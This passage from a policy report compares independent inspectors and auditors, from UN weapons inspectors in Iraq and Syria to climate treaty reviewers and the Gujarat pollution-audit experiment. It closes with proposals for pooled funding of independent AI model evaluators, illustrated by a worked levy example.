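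UNSCOM had a very strong mandate but was institutionally weak. The Council had expected governments to supply its money, equipment and people. Ewen Buchanan, who worked there from 1995, described the arrangement in the *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (Buchanan and Krasno, 2001). Governments chose and paid the professional staff, while the UN paid only the support staff and about $100 a day for the inspectors' living costs in Iraq. France provided protective suits, Britain computers, the United States laboratory equipment, and Germany helicopter support. The British Foreign Office paid Buchanan's own salary.

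Funding was a concern for years. UNSCOM relied for a time on frozen Iraqi assets that the United States had passed to the UN, and then largely on cash from the Gulf states. Its first chairman, Rolf Ekeus, complained about how much time he spent raising funds. From 1996 it received 0.8 per cent of the proceeds from the oil that the UN allowed Iraq to sell to buy food, and it soon took in more than it spent. Well before the scandal that ended it, UNSCOM therefore had a reliable income that no single donor could cut off, but it still kept its seconded staff.

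By Amorim's account, UNSCOM accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and supervised or certified the disposal of over 88,000 chemical munitions. It also uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had hidden until 1995. When Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, defected that year, UNSCOM's leaders realised how systematically Iraq was hiding things from them and set up a unit to study the concealment. Buchanan recalled that the people doing the hiding came largely from the security services and the Special Republican Guard, which also protected the president.

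From that point, the inspectors were legitimately targeting the same organisations that a foreign spy would target. Anyone who learned how the guards moved documents would also learn something about how they moved Saddam Hussein.

In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work on concealment to gather information on those services, which had helped it choose targets for air strikes the month before. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration confirmed part of the story. At UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment to intercept coded Iraqi radio messages. It passed the relevant portion to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, and kept the rest. American officials argued that UN resolutions expressly called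 on states to give UNSCOM information, and that Iraq had chosen to have the same people guard the weapons and the regime.

A second report, in March, alleged conduct that was harder to defend. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, summarises the *Post*'s claim that American technicians, without UNSCOM's knowledge, had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from its cameras, and that the antennas picked up Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. Butler, Ekeus and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, denied knowing of any such operation. The White House would not comment directly. The story relied on unnamed officials, so it is less certain than the eavesdropping that the administration admitted.

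UNSCOM had already lost its access when the spying reports appeared. Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes. But the reports made it much harder to send the same organisation back. Russia wanted UNSCOM abolished, and Butler announced that he would not seek another term. If Butler's and Ekeus's denials were true, the second operation damaged the reputation of an organisation that had done nothing worse than accept a government's equipment and technicians.

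### UNMOVIC, the redesign

The Security Council asked a panel led by Amorim, then Brazil's ambassador to the UN, how inspections might resume. Eleven of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM, including Duelfer, and three from the IAEA. Its praise for the inspectors' record is therefore somewhat less credible, but its recommendations for change are more credible because most members were implicitly criticizing their own organizations. The panel wanted more inspectors on the UN's payroll, a "clear United Nations identity" and an independent source of funding. It also wanted governments to be able to share intelligence with the inspectors but get no information back.

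In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The British inquiry into the Iraq war, in *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, traced the decision to allegations that UNSCOM had been biased and that western intelligence agencies had used it to spy. UNMOVIC kept UNSCOM's legal rights in Iraq but had a new organisation. Its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, prepared the organisational plan (United Nations, 2000).

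Most staff became UN employees. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids them to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. Blix could still use government-paid experts, but only in special circumstances and with his express approval. Governments could pass intelligence to UNMOVIC only through Blix or a single office, whose head would share sensitive material only with people Blix named. A College of Commissioners, with 16 members according to UNMOVIC (2002), advised Blix, and he had to consult it on each written report to the Council. The money again came from Iraqi oil sales, so in a sense Iraq paid for its own review, but it could not withhold the money because the UN controlled it.

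The plan left some gaps. Officials could talk to intelligence agencies to clarify a report and to indicate what would be "of particular interest", and an agency can learn a lot from the questions it receives. Governments could still help supply equipment, although the UN's own buyers were also involved. Renewal also had a drawback, because by April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and anyone who stayed had to compete for a new post.

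None of this got the inspectors into Iraq. The resolution that created UNMOVIC was a compromise. It promised to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated, but did not clearly define cooperation or guarantee that sanctions would end. Iraq rejected it. Amorim's panel had warned that "even the best system would be useless" if it stayed on paper. Inspectors returned only in November 2002, when the United States was openly threatening war.

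The inspectors then worked for less than four months. UNMOVIC found no stockpiles of banned weapons, though it could not account for everything Iraq had once made, and the IAEA reported no evidence that the nuclear programme had been revived. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 anyway. The American-led Iraq Survey Group later searched the country and found no stockpiles either. The reform seems to have secured UNMOVIC's independence, since UNMOVIC declined to confirm the public claims of two powerful Council members, but those members did not treat its findings as settling the matter. The Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007.

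### Who used chemical weapons in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. From 2014 an OPCW fact-finding mission investigated reports of further attacks, but its terms of reference covered only whether chemical weapons had been used, so it did not name the attacker.

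In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2235, which set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Council gave it a one-year mandate and later extended it by another year. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard agent. In October 2017 they concluded that the government had also released sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

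Russia, the Syrian government's ally, had vetoed an extension of the mandate two days before that report came out. In November it vetoed two more drafts, one of which would have extended the mechanism for only 30 days while talks continued. Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples whose handling they could not vouch for. These were real weaknesses, which a better mandate might have addressed, and the investigators had acknowledged that they did not visit the town for security reasons. Theveto left the Council with no investigators. Because the mandate had an expiry date, Russia could end it by blocking its renewal, without persuading anyone to abolish it.

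Supporters of the investigation moved to a forum where no state has a veto. At a special session of the OPCW's conference in June 2018, Britain and others proposed that the organisation's secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. If the conference cannot reach consensus, it decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting. The proposal passed by 82 votes to 24.

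Russia, Syria and other opponents objected that the majority had rewritten the treaty. The convention does not expressly give the secretariat the task of assigning blame, and under Article XV a single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats a proposed amendment. The 2018 decision drew 24 negative votes, so it would have failed as an amendment. Russia also argued that attributing attacks intruded on the Security Council, which has the main responsibility for international peace and can refer crimes for prosecution.

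Supporters relied on Article VIII, which lets the conference consider any matter within the convention's scope and take the measures necessary to ensure compliance. The convention forbids the use of chemical weapons, so in their view the conference cannot ensure compliance without finding out who used them. They could also point to the convention's verification annex, which already requires inspectors to report any information that might help identify a weapon's origin.

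The supporters seem to have the better argument, because the decision placed no new duty on any state and gave inspectors no new access. It changed only what the secretariat could conclude from the evidence it collected. The IAEA needed each state's consent for the Additional Protocol because the protocol lets inspectors into places they could not enter before. The objectors still have a point, since a state that ratified the convention in the 1990s could reasonably have expected accusations to come from governments, not from the staff. The convention allows the conference to seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, with the UN General Assembly's authorisation, but the members have dealt with the dispute by voting instead.

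The secretariat's Investigation and Identification Team began work in 2019. Syria would not deal with it, so the team relied on samples, munition fragments, witnesses and satellite images. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe" that a particular party was responsible. Its first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later the conference suspended Syria's voting rights, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. The penalty was modest for using nerve agent, but Russia could not block it. Inspectors got proper cooperation only after the Assad government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities received OPCW teams the following March.

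### North Korea's sanctions monitors

The Security Council created its Panel of Experts on North Korea in June 2009, after the country's second nuclear test. Resolution 1874 gave the panel up to seven members, and the Council later added an eighth. They were to gather and analyse information on how states were applying the sanctions, especially on breaches. North Korea never let them in, and they mostly examined others, including the shipowners, banks and governments that helped North Korea trade. They did this by writing to governments, tracking ships and visiting countries that agreed to receive them.

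Their reports went through a committee of Council members, who could interfere with them. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the panel to alter a report that described Russian breaches, and then blocked the release of the altered version.

The panel's mandate had to be renewed every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, while 13 members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia argued that the panel had become biased and that the sanctions should have an expiry date. It also had a more direct interest, because the panel had been looking into reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with arms for its war in Ukraine, a trade that the sanctions forbid. The panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions stayed in force, because lifting them would have needed a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed.

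In October 2024 eleven governments announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. They were the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

| | UN Panel of Experts, 2009–2024 | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Security Council resolution 1874 | Joint statement by eleven governments |
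| Membership | Experts whom the UN Secretary-General appointed, including Russian and Chinese nationals | The eleven governments |
| Claim on other states | The Council "urges" all states to cooperate | None |
| Access to North Korea | None | None |
| Main information | States' replies, visits by consent, shipping data, satellite images | The members' own intelligence and open sources |
| Control of publication | Panel, subject to the sanctions committee and the Council | The eleven governments |
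| How it can end | Lapses unless the Council renews it | The members stop taking part |

The new team lost less access than one might expect, because neither body could enter North Korea and the Council had only urged other states to help the panel. The team may even get more information on some subjects, since its members can share intelligence that they would have hesitated to give to a panel with Russian and Chinese experts. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, which Russia would have fought to keep out of a UN document.

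The team's legal standing is much weaker than the panel's. The panel's experts were appointed under a resolution that Russia and China had voted for, and some of them were Russian or Chinese. A government that disliked a finding had to explain why the Council's own experts were wrong. The team's members are allies, nearly all of them hostile to North Korea's programme, and they choose the subjects, supply the evidence and approve the text. Its findings may well be accurate, but a port authority or bank in a country outside the group has less reason to treat them as settled, and Russia and North Korea can dismiss the team as a group of their opponents without answering its evidence.

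## Climate reviews under Kyoto and Paris

Governments reduced the powers of climate reviewers by negotiating new rules, whereas Russia ended two expert investigations by veto and Iran shut inspectors out of its bombed nuclear plants. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, visiting experts could replace a country's emissions figures with their own, and their findings could lead to the country's suspension from international emissions trading. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but its reviewers have neither power and may not comment on whether a country's target is ambitious enough.

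Both treaties belong to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose secretariat in Bonn organises the reviews. Kyoto limited the emissions of most industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012 but set no limits for developing countries, including China and India. By 2008 the reviews covered 39 parties.

### Kyoto's review teams

Governments nominated experts to a roster, and the secretariat picked a team from it for each review. UNFCCC's *Guidelines for review under Article 8 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2012), a proposed update of rules adopted in 2005, describes this process. Each team had two lead reviewers, one from an industrialised country and one from a developing country. Team members served in a personal capacity and could not be nationals of the country under review or have been nominated or funded by it. Richer industrialised countries paid for the experts they supplied,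 and the UNFCCC's usual travel funding covered the rest.

These rules kept a country from choosing or paying its own reviewers, but many reviewers came from countries that would soon be reviewed themselves. That might make reviewers lenient, or careful to apply the standard they would want at home.

The teams examined each country's inventory, its annual estimate of emissions by source. Officials calculate most of these figures rather than measure them, for example by multiplying the tonnes of coal burnt by an emission factor (the amount of carbon dioxide released per tonne). Reviewers checked the calculations against methods published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. They also examined the "national system", the offices, staff and procedures that produced the inventory, and the registry that recorded the country's tradable emission allowances.

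When a team found a problem, it questioned the government and advised it on a correction. If the figures were still incomplete or inconsistent with the IPCC's methods, the team could calculate a substitute estimate, called an "adjustment". UNFCCC's *Good practice guidance and adjustments under Article 5, paragraph 2* (2005) listed methods for reviewers to try in order. The first was the IPCC's simplest standard calculation, the next was to extend the country's own figures from other years, and the last was to use an average from similar countries.

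Adjustments were deliberately unfavourable to the country. A Kyoto allowance depended on emissions in a base year, usually 1990:

allowance = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5 years

A government could therefore gain by overstating its emissions in the base year or understating them later. Reviewers applied "conservativeness factors" to adjust their own estimates in the opposite direction. If they had to recalculate how much carbon newly planted trees had stored above ground, for instance, the country could count only 73 per cent of the result. If correcting a mistake would have helped the country, they kept its original figure. This gave governments a good reason to fix errors themselves.

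A government that disputed an adjustment could take the disagreement to the Compliance Committee, whose members the parties elected. The experts could also raise a "question of implementation" with the committee, but they could not decide it themselves. The term meant a breach of a mandatory rule that affected a country's commitments and that the country had failed to fix. The committee's bureau sent each question to either the facilitative branch, which gave advice, or the enforcement branch, which could impose penalties. The enforcement branch first checked that the question was supported by sufficient evidence and was more than trivial.

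### Greece, 2007–2008

In April 2007, six experts from Switzerland, Slovenia, Finland, China, Argentina and the Philippines spent a week in Athens reviewing Greece's initial report under the Kyoto Protocol. According to UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Greece* (2007), they found that Greece had overestimated some of its base-year emissions and underestimated others. Greece sent more information but no revised estimates, so the team calculated six adjustments, all to energy figures that were too high. Greece then missed the deadline for accepting or rejecting the adjustments, which counted as acceptance under the rules.

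The adjustments reduced base-year emissions by 3.7 per cent, from 111.1 to 107.0 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Under a joint European commitment, Greece had a generous target of 125 per cent of base-year emissions, so its five-year allowance fell from 694.1 to 668.7 million tonnes. This cut of 25.4 million tonnes was about what Greece emitted in two months. It was permanent, because a country could not replace a base-year adjustment once its allowance had been fixed.

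The experts had more trouble with the national system. The National Observatory of Athens had prepared the inventory under a contract that ended in 2007, and the environment ministry was taking over. The experts asked how the observatory would pass on its knowledge and asked to meet the new staff, but no meeting took place. They concluded that they could not confirm the staff's competence or the system's ability to deliver on time, and listed this as a question of implementation.

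According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* (2008), Greece then asked for a hearing, which the enforcement branch held in Bonn in March 2008. Greece said it had clarified responsibilities and made significant progress. The branch acknowledged this but found too little information to show that the system would keep working after another change of staff or contractor. By then Greece had handed part of the technical work to a new contractor. The branch also noted that an inventory due in April 2007 had arrived in November.

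The branch heard from four outside experts, two of whom had been on the team that reviewed Greece. Those two knew the case best, but they were also helping to judge objections to their own report. To its credit, the branch asked the experts whether other teams applied the same methods and how other countries met the same standards.

On 6 March the branch found Greece in non-compliance by consensus. Greece made a further submission, and on 17 April the branch confirmed the finding by eight votes to one. The decision gives no reasons for the dissent. Greece had to produce a plan within three months and lost access to Kyoto's three market mechanisms, which let countries trade allowances with other governments and earn credits from emission-cutting projects in developing or other industrialised countries. Reuters' *Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading* called the punishment unprecedented.

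Greece's first plan, in July, had too little detail for the branch to assess, and in October the branch asked for another. A new review team had visited Athens in September. This time the reviewers discussed the system in depth with the responsible staff, and they raised no question of implementation. UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) records that the ministry now had a five-year contract with the new technical body, substitutes to cover staff turnover, and its own archive of the data. On 13 November, two weeks after Greece submitted a revised plan, the branch restored the country's trading rights.

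The suspension lasted almost seven months. It probably cost Greece little money, since governments did not have to settle their accounts until after 2012. But Greece repaired the system the experts had criticised, and the threat of staying outside the market gave it a reason to do so quickly. The adjustment attracted less attention than the suspension but arguably mattered more, because it cut Greece's allowance without a vote.

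The process worked less well elsewhere. In the year to October 2008, the enforcement branch considered only one other question of implementation, about Canada's registry, and dropped it in June, the day after a hearing. Luxembourg was nearly three years late with a required report and had received only expressions of concern. The Compliance Committee warned that inconsistent reviews and a shortage of experts could seriously compromise the reviewers' work. The committee also relied on money from countries under review. About half of its planned budget for 2008 and 2009 depended on voluntary contributions, and the three donors it thanked (Belgium, Japan and the United Kingdom) were all being reviewed.

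### What Paris reviewers may examine

Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a biennial transparency report. Reviewers examine the country's emissions inventory, its progress towards the target, and the support it provided to other countries, according to *The Technical Expert Review (TER)* (2026) by PATPA, a partnership that helps countries with their reporting. The reviewers check whether the information follows the reporting rules, consider how the country is carrying out its target, and identify where it could improve.

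The secretariat still selects the team and seeks a balance between developed and developing countries. But the rules that governments adopted in Katowice, Poland, in 2018 tell reviewers what they must leave alone. They may not:

- make political judgements
- review whether a country's target is adequate or appropriate, or whether it chose suitable indicators for tracking progress
- review the adequacy of its domestic action
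- review the adequacy of the support it gives to others
- question a developing country's decision to use the lighter reporting rules available to countries with limited capacity.

These prohibitions leave reviewers little room to widen their role by interpretation, as the ILO's Committee of Experts did. If a government sets a target that its existing policies will meet, reviewers can confirm that it is on course but cannot add that the target is too easy. They can report that a country's data are incomplete and recommend a correction, but they cannot substitute their own figures and reduce an allowance.

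Reviewers under the Paris Agreement also cannot refer a country for punishment. The agreement has a 12-member committee on implementation and compliance, which UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee* describes as "expert-based and facilitative in nature". The committee can open a case on its own initiative when a country fails to submit a required document, such as its target or a mandatory report, but it cannot use that power to examine the quality of what a country submits. When reviewers find significant and persistent departures from the reporting rules, the committee may take up the matter only if the country consents. It can then hold a dialogue, help the country look for finance or recommend an action plan, but it cannot impose sanctions. Under these rules, the committee could have considered the weaknesses in Greece's national system only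 if Greece had agreed.

### The first round of reviews

Countries had to submit their first biennial reports by the end of 2024, and a few volunteered to submit early. The first three reviews, of Andorra, Guyana and Panama, took place in 2024. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* reports that the secretariat had completed 50 reviews by the end of 2025, with more than 300 experts taking part. The busiest period was the first half of 2025, with 29 reviews by the same article's count, 25 of them held in the country under review.

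According to PATPA's *Transparency Outlook*, governments had submitted 130 reports by March 2026, 88 of them from developing countries. The secretariat planned 32 reviews for the first quarter. Even if all of these took place, 48 reports would still need review, and countries must submit their second reports by 31 December 2026. About a third of the parties had not submitted a first report, although the least developed countries and small island states may choose when to report.

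The reviews also help the countries being reviewed. When experts examined Lebanon's report in Bonn in March 2026, they worked with the government to identify where it needed more capacity, and UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* includes those needs alongside the findings. In a further stage, other governments can question a country about its progress in an open session. Twelve parties had gone through it by the end of 2025, including South Africa, Kazakhstan and the European Union.

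Reviews under Paris have been difficult to keep consistent. Kyoto's teams checked similar inventories against the same kind of numerical limit, whereas Paris targets can take very different forms. In May 2026, 87 lead reviewers agreed on guidance for eight problems that had come up in the reviews. UNFCCC's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to differences in countries' targets, reporting methods and technical capacity. The lead reviewers also concluded that new working practices had improved the quality of the reviews, though they were assessing their own work.

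### Authority and participation

Expert reviewers have less power over countries under the Paris Agreement than they had under the Kyoto Protocol. They can no longer change a figure with legal consequences, treat a government's silence as acceptance, or start a case that the government cannot block.

The Paris ban on judging targets is a less obvious loss, because Kyoto's experts could not judge them either. They also had to refrain from political judgements, and the treaty had already set the limits they worked with. The important change is that each government now sets its own target, and the official expert who later examines its progress has to take that target as given. Under Kyoto, governments bargained over one another's limits, so they could resist a very weak offer before it became law. Governments now assess their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", but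 this does not single out countries whose targets are too weak.

One argument for the Paris design is that it covers more countries. Kyoto's strict review of 39 parties could do nothing about rising emissions in countries it did not cover. Three of the six experts who went to Athens came from China, Argentina and the Philippines, which had no Kyoto limits and did not face this kind of review. All three countries have their own reporting duties under Paris.

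Kyoto's penalties were also weaker than they looked. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next commitment period. It could avoid this by declining to take on a limit for that period or by leaving the protocol. Canada withdrew in 2012, and the United States had never joined. Suspension from emissions trading worked on Greece partly because Greece wanted to keep trading.

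It is harder to show that governments would have refused anything stronger than the Paris review. Countries gained the right to set their own targets at the same time as the expert reviewers lost their powers of correction. Many governments might have joined mainly because they could set their own targets, and might have tolerated a firmer check on their figures. Reviewers could adjust a country's emissions inventory without judging its target or imposing a penalty. The gentler review has not secured universal membership either, since the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

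The bargain therefore seems partly justified. Governments had good reason to expect that many countries would reject outside judgement of their targets, but they gave up more of Kyoto's technical checking than that concern required. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) notes that they must review the Paris reporting and review rules for the first time by 2028, which will give them a chance to reconsider. Restoring the experts' power to adjust figures would return some of their authority, but it would also add work to a system that had not finished reviewing the first round of reports.

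## Auditors paid by the firms they check

Companies usually choose and pay the accountants who check their books, the bodies that certify their products and, in AI, many of the outsiders who test their models. Countries could not choose or pay their own reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol. The best evidence on how this affects an audit comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers stopped about half of a group of factories from choosing and paying their own auditors and compared the results with those from the other factories.

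### How the conflict works

A firm that chooses its own auditor can hire one it expects to be lenient, so auditors can win customers by being known for leniency. A firm that wants only a clean report also has no reason to pay for careful testing, and an auditor who skips the tests can charge less. If an auditor reports a violation, the firm can replace them, and they lose the next year's fee. Honest auditors may therefore lose business to less scrupulous ones even if nobody offers a bribe.

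The same thing can happen in large and sophisticated markets. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recall in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get a top rating for its securities from one credit rating agency would go to another.

Licensing and reputation both work against the conflict of interest. A regulator can withdraw an auditor's licence, although licences did not help much in Gujarat's system. A reputation for honesty is also worth money to an auditor if the people who read the reports insist on it.

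### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report.

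Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit. Proper sampling and analysis at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently were not taking all the readings they reported.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned half of 633 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for 2009 and 2010. They then removed the plants that turned out not to need an audit. This left 473, most of them textile factories, with 233 in the new system and 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

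- *Random assignment.* The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- *A flat fee from a central pool.* Auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit whatever they found. The money came from funds raised for the study, not from the plants.
- *Back-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings at the same spots, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
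- *A bonus for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system, which let the researchers compare false reporting in the two groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
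| False reports of compliance, all pollutants (percentage points by which audits exceeded back-checks) | 28.8 | about 5.4 |
| Audit readings of airborne particles just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles just under the legal limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, which is low enough to appear compliant but not so low as to raise suspicion. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

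Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. They reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system than at plants in the other. The auditors therefore seem to have responded to their incentives, and the improvement can't be explained by auditors who were more honest joining the scheme.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, which was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old system about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the researchers cap the top 1 per cent of readings.

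The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. These plants also faced the greatest risk of punishment. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with under 10 per cent for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

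### What the experiment cannot separate

Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show whether pooled payment would have worked without the back-checks, or whether random assignment would have worked at the old fee. Even the change in payment combined a new payer with a fee nearly twice as high.

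The bonus is a partial exception because it began a year later. Reported pollution in the new system then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so some other change that season might explain the rise.

The parts probably depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still not test. If plants still chose their auditors, the rewards for leniency would weaken the effect of back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor will not test properly if the fee is less than the tests cost.

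Gujarat adopted part of the package across the state in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that plants pay a fixed price and software assigns the auditor at random. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that officials were still scrutinising the audit reports and had not hired academics to repeat the measurements on site. A former official said only the "practicable" suggestions had gone ahead. Gujarat had left out the repeat measurements, which expose false readings, so the experiment's results may not hold for the version it adopted.

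India's central government issued national Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. The rules also require auditors to be assigned at random, according to the legal information site TaxTMI. But *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, from Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in authority and transparency could damage the auditors' credibility.

### Boeing, PIP and Enron

Other failures of paid checking have had causes that a pooled fee would not remove. For example, a regulator that delegates reviews can be left without the knowledge it needs to notice a bad one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do some of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, a new flight-control system could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and it contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. An international panel of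 aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the system to assess it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers doing the delegated work.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone until French inspectors caught it in 2010. PIP had hired a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, to assess its quality system under EU rules. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never examined the implants or PIP's business records. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine products or check business records unless they had evidence that a product might be defective. A certifier with a narrow duty to inspect can miss a fraud like this no matter who pays it. The EU now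 requires unannounced visits at least once every five years.

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored Enron's misconduct to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The consulting and other work roughly doubled the income Andersen could lose, but the audit fee alone was a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

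In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, but companies still choose and pay their auditors through a committee of directors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, had urged Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require this.

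### The audit regulator and its budget

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines auditors. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay it a fee, so no company can punish it by withholding money. But the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget, and since 2025 its opponents have tried to abolish or restrain it:

- On 30 April 2025 a House committee voted 30 to 22 to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC, according to CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB* (2025). The plan stalled in June at the Senate parliamentarian, as CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee* reports.
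- In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget 9.4 per cent lower, including a 52 per cent pay cut for the chair, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). It also appointed a new chair and three other new members to the five-member board.
- In March the SEC was recruiting its own group to investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) infers that the group may take over the board's role as the main enforcer.
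- In June the board itself proposed to rescind a 2024 rule that the largest auditors must hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.
- In November it adopted a budget of $350 million for 2027, as Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports. That is about 3 per cent below the 2026 figure.

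The compulsory fee protected the board from the companies that paid it, but not from the officials who decide how much the board may spend. The SEC's arguments do have some merit. Its chairman says the fee works as a tax on companies and that somebody must restrain a powerful regulator. Its chief accountant adds that the board has to keep investigations confidential until they end, which encourages audit firms to drag them out.

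### Two proposals for AI

AI developers often decide whether outsiders test their models. They may also choose and pay the testers, as Anthropic did when it hired Accenture to supply embedded evaluators. Under two proposals, developers would instead pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the evaluators.

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund run by an independent non-profit. Companies might contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for a top company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. The fund would set eligibility rules, rotate evaluators after a set period and protect those who report interference. Basing contributions on capital spending is one weakness, because a developer that rents computing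 power from a cloud provider may have little capital spending of its own.

The proposal is modelled on TÜV, the German system of technical inspection that began after a boiler explosion in 1865. That is a reasonable choice, but PIP's certifier was a TÜV company, so the fund would also need a firm rule on what evaluators must examine.

Kalkar and her colleagues want a law to make the payments compulsory. A separate body would license the evaluators. Under it, a fund administrator with its own governance would collect the money and assign the work. Fees would depend on the expected workload. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan that states the question, methods and evidence needed, and an allocation committee would judge technical quality before comparing prices. A developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but it could not choose one.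 Payment would follow agreed milestones and would not depend on the result.

The proposal cites the PCAOB as a precedent for collecting the money. The PCAOB's fees fund the supervisor, but companies still hire their own auditors, so it is not a precedent for assigning evaluators. Gujarat's arrangement is much closer to the proposal.

### A worked example

The example below combines Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05 per cent with the five accounts that Kalkar and her colleagues propose. All other figures are invented.

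Three developers spend $48 billion, $24 billion and $8 billion on AI infrastructure in a year:

levy = capital spending × 0.0005

They therefore pay $24 million, $12 million and $4 million, and the fund divides the $40 million as follows.

| Account | What it pays for | Invented amount |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Planned evaluations | $26m |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, incidents, retests after a fix | $6m |
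| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, proficiency tests, reusable methods | $4m |
| Public reporting | Summaries of findings across evaluations | $1m |
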